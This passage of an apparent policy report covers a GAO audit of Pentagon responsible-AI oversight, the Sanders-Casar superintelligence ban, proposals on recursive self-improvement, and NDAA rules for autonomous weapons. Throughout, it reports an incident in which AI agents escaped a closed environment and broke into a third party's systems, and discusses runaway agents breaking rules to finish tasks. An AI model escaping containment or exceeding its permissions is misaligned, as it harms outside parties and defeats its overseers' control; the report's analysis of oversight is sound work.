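The July incident showed that agents from a leading company can escape a closed environment and break into a third party's systems, but a single incident can't establish how likely this is on a military network, where permissions and tasks differ. To estimate that, someone would have to run the Pentagon's agents under the Pentagon's conditions and observe what they do, which is the kind of work Blumenthal says the Pentagon has avoided.

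### The GAO audit of October 2026

About a month after Blumenthal's remarks, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated October 14, 2026, that offered the most detailed public evidence on whether he was right. The auditors had started work in September 2024, before Trump returned to office, after a Senate committee report on the fiscal year 2025 defense bill asked GAO to review how the Pentagon carries out and oversees its guidance on responsible AI.

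"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted a set of ethical principles. One of them, "governable," requires that people be able to disengage or shut off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six areas of work, called tenets. In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan that broke the tenets into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort," and assigned each to an office. The Pentagon therefore had a written rule that covers runaway AI more than six years before Blumenthal spoke, but it is unclear who checks that the systems meet it.

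The plan was also meant to speed adoption by making AI systems trustworthy, on the reasoning that people are slow to use AI they do not trust. GAO likewise writes that the Pentagon must develop AI responsibly so that its people can adopt it "quickly and confidently." Hegseth's January memo, by contrast, lists testing among the obstacles to speed.

For part of the audit, GAO chose ten parts of the Pentagon and surveyed each about one AI project. They were the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that handle intelligence, mapping and defense against weapons of mass destruction. Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher, so the ten projects make up less than 3 percent of the total. GAO warns that the sample cannot be used to estimate how common any problem is across the Pentagon.

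### What the ten project offices reported

The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025. These are the main results, from Bot Mutiny and from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
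| Operational risks | Six had identified them, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Project requirements that match the responsible-AI tenets | Four said there were none |

The third row is the most relevant to Blumenthal's charge. Four of ten offices said they had not identified the operational risks of their own projects. That is a bad result for an organization that tells Congress it takes AI safety seriously. But the other six had identified theirs, so it would be wrong to say that the Pentagon does not assess the risks of AI. Some of the four may also have been working on early-stage projects that had no operations to assess yet. However, an office could count a sensor that fails in fog as an operational risk without considering whether software might exceed its permissions.

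The rows also suggest that the offices found it easier to set up an oversight body than to get it to act. Nine had or planned such a body, but only seven had got as far as oversight activities. Three could not say whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Monitoring is needed because an agent can pass every test beforehand and still go astray in a situation that nobody thought to test.

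Three of the ten projects involved weapons, some meant to see through camouflage and others to recognize targets. Officials told GAO that Pentagon projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). This is worrying, but target recognition usually fails by getting the target wrong, and a project office could deal with that danger thoroughly and still know nothing about the runaway agents Blumenthal described. GAO's sample also included agentic AI, where his worry does apply.

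### The plan, the office and the council

In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pentagon published its 2022 plan, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete. The Pentagon had aimed to complete 56 percent by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76 percent by 2025 and 84 percent by 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The 35 tasks it had finished were still one short of the 2024 target of about 36, and it would have had to finish 19 more in under six months to meet the 2026 target of about 54.

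This count can mislead in either direction because the tasks differ in difficulty and importance. One of the first that the Pentagon completed was for its components to appoint or hire people to lead the work, which matters less than whether those people then test anything. The 29 unfinished tasks might be minor or might be the core of the plan. More fundamentally, GAO found that the Pentagon tracked how many tasks it had finished but had no measure of whether it was putting responsible AI into practice. Even if it had finished all 64, it could not have shown from its own figures that its systems had become safer.

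The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help other offices with this work, had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, Oliverio reported. A 2023 memo had authorized the ten, including an AI ethicist and specialists in systems engineering. Officials told GAO that the division was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while its parent organization, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, was restructuring.

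The Pentagon has a partial defense. Its central office writes guidance and the services and agencies carry it out, so seven vacancies in that office need not mean that nobody is assessing risk. But the services rely on the central office for tools and advice, and some of them said they weren't getting enough. A Marine Corps office reported that the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. Separation from the internet is the best protection against an AI escaping from those systems, but the Marines lacked the tools to examine what an AI might do inside them.

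The Responsible AI Working Council, the permanent group where offices are meant to share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, at least some of which were also safety work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk. Officials from four components told GAO that they ran into problems during the gap and could have used help. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to find out what others were doing while it built its own governance system. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, so GAO thinks it could lapse again.

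Critics can't blame Hegseth for all of this. The council stopped meeting in the last months of the Biden administration, and the Pentagon was behind on its plan well before he signed the January 2026 memo, though the memo may have made things worse.

### Whether the Pentagon is able to assess the risk

Blumenthal praised the Pentagon's ability, and some evidence supports him. By 2024 a Pentagon program had developed and publicly released software for testing AI. The Pentagon had also issued guidance to help its components identify and deal with the risks of generative AI, according to the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD 2024*. Few organizations have as much experience of testing dangerous machines. If the Pentagon has the ability and lacks only the will, an order from the defense secretary would be enough to meet his complaint.

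More recent evidence suggests that the Pentagon is also short of testing staff. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support, projecting savings of $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active projects on one of the military's fast tracks for new weapons. Its staff warned that the services could use such fast tracks to avoid legally required tests. GAO concluded that the office will have difficulty overseeing tests effectively if the shortage continues. These figures cover all weapons, but AI weapons need the same testers.

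The Pentagon may not know how short it is of AI specialists. An earlier GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills.

Until August 2025, the chief digital and AI officer reported to the deputy secretary of defense. A memo that month moved the post under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* reports that some analysts worried the move could create "new bureaucratic barriers" to fielding AI. Someone who shares Blumenthal's concern would worry instead that the people responsible for safe AI would have a hard time telling Michael to wait, since they now answer to him and his office also runs the Barrier Removal Board. He might still protect them, because an accident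 would embarrass him more than anyone.

Even the Responsible AI Division combines the two aims. Officials told GAO that its job was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy and regulatory barriers. The small office can do both while tests go well, but after a bad result somebody has to decide which aim comes first, and Hegseth's memo strongly favors speed.

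The audit supports Blumenthal's claim that the Pentagon has left much of the work undone. But the Pentagon may be less able to do that work than he supposes, in which case an order to assess the risk would produce little unless it came with more staff.

### What the Pentagon agreed to do

GAO recommended that the chief digital and AI officer give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the staffing needs of the Responsible AI Division. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email, but neither had a completion date when EconoTimes reported on them in late October. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration, which were still open in May 2026.

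Agreement with a GAO recommendation can lead to action, but it can take a long time. In 2022 GAO called for a process to keep the Pentagon's AI strategy up to date, and the Pentagon met that request in March 2024, according to GAO. The promise on staffing is also hard to reconcile with what officials had told the auditors about the vacancies. The January memo changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI, so the Pentagon may drop some of the 29 unfinished tasks.

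Hiring seven people and writing a charter would not delay any deployment or the release of a company's next model. Pentagon officials could therefore accept both recommendations in October without going back on anything they had said in September.

But the Pentagon could carry out both in full without doing what Blumenthal asked. GAO set out to review guidance and how the Pentagon implements it and oversees the results. A survey on those subjects can show that an office has not identified its risks, but it takes an experiment to find out whether an agent on a military network would break its rules to finish a task. The Department of War's inspector general had earlier found that the AI office needed to act to ensure effective governance, but that evaluation covered only strategy and policy and left AI products for a possible later review.

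GAO's figures also would not reflect any study of runaway agents that the Pentagon began in response to the Hugging Face break-in. The project offices answered the survey about a year before the break-in, and GAO's summaries of their projects stop at March 2026. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures in August, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc." Blumenthal sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee and may know more about such work than the public does, which gives his word some weight. The Pentagon could still easily answer him by telling the committee which of its agents it has tested for runaway behavior and what the tests found.

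## Senator Sanders and the proposal to ban superintelligent AI

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, made much larger demands than Blumenthal, but he directed them at AI companies. He wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently and halt development of the most advanced models until a new federal department has written rules for them. Népszava counts him among the critics of the Pentagon's stance, but his statements that month were about AI development in general. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that he objected to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules." In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office promised to stop "AI oligarchs," and neither remark mentions the Pentagon.

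The dates also make it unlikely that Sanders wrote the bill as a reply to Pentagon officials. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, a week before Michael's "doom loop" remark and nine days before Amodei asked companies to slow down. They unveiled the full proposal on September 23.

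### From jobs to loss of control

Népszava reports that Sanders wants slower development because of concerns about jobs, and his earlier bills support this. On March 25 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders said he feared Congress was "totally unprepared for the magnitude of the changes." In June he proposed a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

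The findings in the March bill cite the industry's own predictions about jobs. Amodei said AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Elon Musk said AI and robots will replace all jobs. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) also includes Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon." Sanders was therefore already worried about catastrophe in the spring, when most of the attention went to jobs and data centers.

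By September, Sanders was talking mainly about control of AI. His announcement cited the Hugging Face break-in, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he told the Associated Press in an interview published in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). He asked whether anyone wants a system smarter than humans that could act independently of them. In a call with reporters, he warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and of dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system.

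His argument relies on what the companies admit. He said that "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control it is irresponsible" to let them build more advanced products (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). That overstates what Amodei conceded. Amodei thinks extra time would make AI much safer, which is a reason to slow down, not to stop for good. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence is better support for a ban. Some people inside the companies want one. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, endorsed the bill and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

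Sanders's two worries don't lead to quite the same policy. An AI can replace a worker while doing exactly what its owner wants, and it need not be superintelligent. A ban on superintelligence would block the systems that could replace nearly everyone, but it would do little for a junior accountant whose employer finds existing models good enough to do the job.

### What the bill would prohibit

The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the final text. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan, the bill text requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. The word "match" would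 also have covered AI that is only as good as people. Even the narrower version leaves unclear whose performance counts, because software can outdo the average person at most tasks and still fall short of specialists.

A system also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it performs on other tasks.

The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). Others include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans,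 and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the six traits, even for internal use.

The moratorium is a separate provision with a different trigger. It applies to systems trained with 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, passed that mark. The moratorium would therefore cover the next model from every frontier company. It would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

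The pause has no end date, although its sponsors call it temporary. The "fully staffed" condition is demanding, since the Pentagon has struggled to fill ten positions in its Responsible AI Division and Sanders and Casar are proposing a whole cabinet department. A president who disliked the moratorium could end it by staffing the department quickly and approving lax rules. If hiring dragged on instead, American companies could be idle for years.

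Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Whether the ban would bind the Pentagon

According to the sponsors' summary, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. The summary mentions no exemption for military or classified work, which suggests that Sanders and Casar wanted the ban to apply to everyone. But omitting an exemption might not be enough to bind the Pentagon.

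Reason describes the ban on precursor traits as applying to any "person," a word that American courts presume does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied this presumption and held that a federal agency could not use a patent-challenge procedure open to any "person." Whether the ban would cover the Pentagon therefore depends on how the bill defines its terms, and neither the summary nor the press accounts describe a definition that includes federal agencies.

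The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't help the sponsors. US law makes it a crime for private parties to build a nuclear weapon, while the government maintains thousands of them. If Congress treated superintelligence the same way, only the government would be allowed to build it.

If the ban does bind the Pentagon, the National Security Agency would probably have to give up Mythos, because the model's hacking ability is close to a trait on the list. Pentagon officials could then complain of "unilateral disarmament" with more justification than they had in September. The Pentagon might also have to give up the frontier models behind GenAI.mil. The new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, so it would need staff with clearances to inspect classified networks, and it would have the authority over military AI that the Pentagon's own small oversight office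 lacks.

Even if the ban does not bind the Pentagon, it would affect the department through its suppliers. Google and OpenAI are certainly "persons," and they could not build new frontier models for anyone, including the military, during the moratorium. Hegseth's order to deploy each model within 30 days of its release would stay in force, but there would be no new models to deploy. The Pentagon could try to train its own, but it has been buying models from companies because they have the expertise.

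Congress could also exempt contractors from the ban when they work for the military. That would protect the Pentagon's supply of AI but defeat much of Sanders's purpose. He fears a system that acts independently of human control, which would be no safer if the military owned it. The exemption would also move the most dangerous research to where the public can see the least of it.

The bill has little bearing on most military AI, however the courts interpret it. Its tests depend on what a system can do and how much computation went into training it, not on how people use it. Software that identifies vehicles in drone video would normally meet none of these tests, even if its output leads directly to an air strike.

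### The objection that the bill bans existing AI

Reason's main complaint is that the bill would outlaw today's AI, based on the sponsors' own words. In their September press release, Sanders and Casar said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill bans both abilities. If the press release is accurate, the leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as the bill took effect.

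Casar told critics that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He is right about the moratorium, which leaves smaller models alone. But the ban on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, has no size threshold, so his reply does not answer the objection. It also only partly answers the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, because the bill would halt the "more capable AI systems" that its president argued could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

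The sponsors could make a better reply, which is that they meant the bill to cover current systems. Under their summary, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities," which implies that they expect some existing models to have such capabilities and want the companies to remove them. A person who thinks the Hugging Face agents were dangerous can consistently want to ban agents like them. But the sponsors would then have to defend taking widely used products off the market, and they would need to give companies time to comply before anyone risked prison. It is also unclear whether a developer can remove a model's ability to hack without making it worse at writing ordinary software.

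Some people who share Sanders's worries think he went too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI companies, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needs an AI agency, and he is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. He was responding to the September 3 announcement, before the full text was released, but the ban in that text is still permanent. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously and asked for "a more measured approach."

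### The objection about China

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said in mid-September that a moratorium would hand China the advantage. The Pentagon makes the same argument against slowing military AI. It applies better to the Sanders-Casar bill than to most other demands in Congress, because the bill would stop American companies immediately while Chinese companies could continue.

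President Trump made a similar case at the United Nations on September 22. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot." The second remark weakens the first as an argument against any pause, since a country with a big lead can lose some of it and still be ahead. That leaves open how big the lead is and how long a halt it would survive.

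Sanders and Casar's bill directs the government to seek international agreements banning superintelligence and to use export controls to keep others from building it. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss limits with Chinese president Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington the week the sponsors unveiled their text. Sanders had called for a "global" pause on September 3, but the pause in his bill applies only to the United States and does not depend on China's agreement.

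Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory U.S. pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." That is a fair point against self-regulation, but Johnson could accept it and still ask what China would do.

Sanders's remarks about control suggest a stronger answer. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds one first gains no "advantage," as Johnson calls it, and only reaches a disaster sooner. This is a good argument for the permanent ban but a weaker one for the moratorium, which would also stop models that are far short of superintelligence and that people can mostly control. China could benefit militarily from such models while American companies waited for the new department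 to open. To prevent this, the sponsors need either an agreement with China or a short pause, but their bill doesn't guarantee either one.

Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted to start with diplomacy. On the day of the unveiling, he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards," which would be easier to negotiate than a worldwide ban.

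### Casar's narrower ban

The next proposals focused on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Khanna announced the first on September 29, a broad bill to regulate the industry that included a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

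Casar took up the idea in early November with a post that read "Ban RSI." The day before, the nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason reported that Casar, in an interview released on November 11, proposed a "skinny bill" dealing only with RSI. He wanted the next Congress to prioritize it and thought some Republicans might vote for it.

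The narrower ban is attractive because it would target the process that worries Amodei most, require no new cabinet department, and leave alone the many uses of AI that Casar says he likes. But when the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

A definition will be hard to write because AI already helps with much AI research, and there is no obvious point at which an engineer's coding assistant becomes a system that improves itself. Lawmakers could forbid a practice, such as letting AI run the development of its successor without human approval of each major step. Or they could forbid any model capable of doing that work, as the September bill does. Banning the practice would slow the arrival of new models but leave the military free to use every model it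 has, while banning the capability could make it illegal to supply the Pentagon with the models it uses now.

Johnson's objection would apply to either version. RSI may be the quickest way to extend a lead, so a country that gives it up unilaterally takes a bigger risk than one that gives up domestic surveillance, for example. That could make Republican support harder to find than Casar expects.

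### The bill in December 2026

The Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493, had not become law by early December. The Associated Press had described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that struggled to agree on much milder rules, and Roll Call's report on the unveiling named no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar. Sanders aimed partly to influence the elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said on the day of the unveiling (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

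The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Conditions will be better for them, at least in the House, where Democrats won the majority in November. Casar will again lead the Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, according to *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026). Jeffries has called for a law of his own, and as Speaker he will have a large say in whether the House votes on Casar's bill.

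## Representative Jeffries's call for a law, and the defense bill for 2027

On Sunday, September 13, the day after Amodei published his essay, Hakeem Jeffries said on television that lawmakers should "act urgently" to slow the pace at which companies develop AI, "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged." He did not name a bill, and his remarks in ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) do not mention the Pentagon.

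In a hostile article, *Jeffries demands Congress rush to regulate AI*, Benson (2026) complained that Jeffries offered nothing more specific than a promise to discuss AI at a caucus meeting that Tuesday. This accurately describes the interview. On the day of the meeting, Prior (2026), in *Hakeem Jeffries Calls On Congress To Act 'Immediately' On AI Regulation*, again reported an urgent appeal but mentioned no bill. This is probably the demand that Népszava reported two days later.

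Népszava also reported that new rules would create a review procedure and organize the decisions of autonomous AI systems around human judgment, two details missing from the American accounts. The subject of the Hungarian sentence is the legislature, although the details look like Jeffries's terms because they come directly after his appeal.

The details fit the yearly defense bill (NDAA) much better than Jeffries's remarks. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill for fiscal year 2027 uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in several places. The phrase comes from the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, which also requires senior officials to review such weapons. Politico's reporters may have discussed Jeffries's appeal and then the pending bill, and the Hungarian summary may have combined the two. This is an inference, but it would explain why Jeffries,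 who was talking about AI companies, seems to have asked for a rule about weapons.

Jeffries had criticized the Pentagon by name earlier in the year. In *Leader Jeffries Statement on Trump Administration's Attack on Civil Liberties*, issued on February 27, 2026, he accused Trump and the department of wanting to use AI to spy on Americans, and praised Anthropic for resisting.

### Why Jeffries had no bill to name

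House Democrats had not agreed on an AI law. Jeffries had set up a Democratic commission on AI because, he said in an announcement from Lofgren's office, Republicans had abandoned a bipartisan task force. By June his members were divided between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation, and a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). At a CNBC summit, Jeffries called an executive order Trump had just issued "incomplete" and "voluntary," and talked of resuming bipartisan work in the next Congress, according to a transcript from his office. In September he no longer wanted to wait for the next Congress.

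Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026) reported that 107 House Democrats, about half of Jeffries's caucus, asked Speaker Mike Johnson on September 16 to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Four members of the House AI Caucus wrote separately to Johnson and Jeffries, and each said that voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough. One of the four, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, said, "We have legislative proposals ready." Her FRONTIER Act was among the bills under discussion.

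Johnson indicated the same day that the recess would go ahead. On September 17, as the House left for the recess, Jeffries appeared with two other Democratic leaders to press for votes, and he described the Hugging Face break-in.

Two weeks earlier, Republican leaders had played down the chances of anything on AI and planned to act in September only on bills that Congress has to pass, such as the defense policy bill (NDAA), according to Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around* (2026). That left the NDAA as the most realistic way to get any AI rule into law in 2026. But the NDAA is suited to rules for the Pentagon, while Jeffries had asked for a law about the companies.

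### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rule is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that such weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

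That standard is looser than it sounds. *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but doesn't have to control it by hand or approve each shot. Once deployed, the weapon can operate by itself. An officer could therefore send a drone into an area where enemy tanks are moving and let it choose which one to hit. The directive allows such a drone if the right officials approve it, but Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would probably have ruled out using Claude in it.

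The word "appropriate" allows for very different weapons. A ship under attack by a dozen missiles needs defenses that fire faster than a sailor can react, and nobody wants that speed in a strike on a building. But the Pentagon decides what is appropriate, and outsiders have no number or test to check its decision against.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second review before the military uses it in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Some weapons are exempt from both reviews, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research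 and engineering, takes part in the first review.

Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements in cases of "urgent military need." The United States was at war with Iran for much of 2026, so they could easily have cited such a need. Because the directive is not a statute, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may also be able to waive it.

### Trump's order to rewrite the directive

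On June 5, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterward. According to Basumallik and colleagues, who quote the memorandum, the update should account for the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and lead to the "deliberate adoption" of systems that stay within the military's lines of authority.

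Neither purpose makes clear whether the rules would become stricter or looser. "Deliberate" suggests care, but in the same memorandum Trump gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. An update could add tests for weapons that run on frontier models, or shorten the reviews so that those weapons reach the field sooner.

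The 90 days ended on September 3, ten days before Jeffries's interview. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. If he changed the directive, the armed services committees should know how, because a 2023 law entitles them to a briefing within 30 days of any change.

That law was the first of three in which Congress demanded information about the directive:

| NDAA for fiscal year | What the Pentagon must tell the defense committees |
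|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive and the reasons for it, within 30 days |
| 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including those with waivers, every year through 2029 |
| 2026 | Each waiver, in writing and within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration |

The notices about waivers must be unclassified, so a member of Congress could discuss the main facts in public, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. The Pentagon must say how long it expects a waiver to last, but it does not have to report an extension. Basumallik and colleagues worry that a waiver could last for years without drawing attention, and propose that Congress require regular updates.

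All three laws help Congress find out what the Pentagon has done, but none prevents Hegseth from weakening or deleting the standard, as long as he tells the committees within a month.

### What a law would add

If Congress wrote the standard into a statute, the Pentagon could no longer change it alone, and the Barrier Removal Board would lose any power to waive it. A later defense secretary who disliked the standard would have to persuade both chambers to repeal it, and in the meantime Congress could refuse to fund a weapon that violated it.

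A statute would also affect the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into those contracts, and in April Google agreed to such terms for its Gemini models, including on classified systems, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. Both companies say they oppose mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human oversight. But a use that breaks a Pentagon directive can still be lawful, so Google's contract may not rule it out. If Congress made that use illegal, no "any lawful use" contract would permit it, and companies would not have to fight the Pentagon over it as Anthropic did.

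The best argument for legislation is that Congress has the constitutional authority to set limits on the military. This should appeal to people on both sides of the Anthropic dispute, since Hegseth objected to a supplier setting those limits.

Still, a law that merely copied the directive would only stop the Pentagon from changing the wording on its own. The Pentagon would continue to decide what level of judgment is "appropriate." Courts rarely hear disputes about how the military uses its weapons, so enforcement would depend mostly on Congress.

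Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress for a more exact standard, a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. It argues that an operator who doesn't have at least a few seconds to think can "collapse into a rubber-stamping function." An inspector could use a system's logs to check compliance with this rule, but not with the word "appropriate." But one number can't suit every weapon. A five-second delay could be fatal for the crew of that ship under missile attack, and five seconds is a very weak requirement for an air strike that officers have been planning since the morning. Witnesses at a Senate hearing in September also questioned how much human approval accomplishes in practice.

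Basumallik and colleagues see the opposite risk, that detailed rules will be too rigid or quickly go out of date. They suggest that Congress let a strict law expire after one or two years unless lawmakers renew it. That would force Congress to revisit the rules, but the Pentagon could also wait for the law to expire.

### How the House and Senate texts differ

The House Armed Services Committee approved its NDAA on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The committee's text would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09. Trump had given Hegseth 90 days to do the same. Unlike Trump, the committee specified some of the content. The new policy would have to preserve the responsibility of human commanders and include procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises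 and ends each use of force.

The Senate committee wrote much more of the policy itself. Its text sets a minimum standard for the Pentagon's rules and, according to Basumallik and colleagues, goes into considerably more detail than the House version on how the department would govern these weapons. The Senate text is stronger if Congress wants limits that will remain in place even if the Pentagon changes its mind.

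But the Senate committee did not address the directive's waiver process, so lawyers could disagree about whether waivers would still be allowed. One could argue that an official cannot waive a standard that Congress has put into law unless Congress permits it. Even a weapon that the military needs urgently would then have to meet the full standard. The Pentagon could answer that Congress has known about the waivers for years, passed a law in 2025 requiring notice of them, and would have abolished them openly if it had wanted to. If that reading prevailed, the law might change little in wartime, when officials would be most inclined to use waivers.

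The House text may be broader in one respect, because its requirement on commanders applies to "autonomous systems or artificial intelligence-enabled systems." Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, because people decide whether to strike. But it is AI-enabled, so the House requirement might apply when officers use it to plan an attack. The Pentagon would then have to be able to name the person responsible for a strike that began with a computer's suggestion. This would help with accountability afterward, but it would not ensure that the officer had the time or information to judge the target well.

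The main AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues describe in the two bills do not cover domestic surveillance or nuclear command. They wrote in July and covered only the most notable items, so one of the bills may address either subject. If neither does, the NDAA would leave out the one thing Jeffries had accused the Pentagon of planning. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons, but that was a policy statement, which a later president can replace as easily as Hegseth can replace a directive.

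### Provisions that would slow adoption, and provisions that would speed it

Both committees also wanted the military to use more AI. Basumallik and colleagues mention provisions in the committee texts on using AI agents "at scale and speed," on competition in AI procurement, and on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon. The likely effects on the military's adoption of AI are as follows:

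| Provision | Likely effect on adoption |
|---|---|
| Detailed policy on autonomous weapons (Senate) | Slower for those weapons, especially if the Pentagon can't waive the standard |
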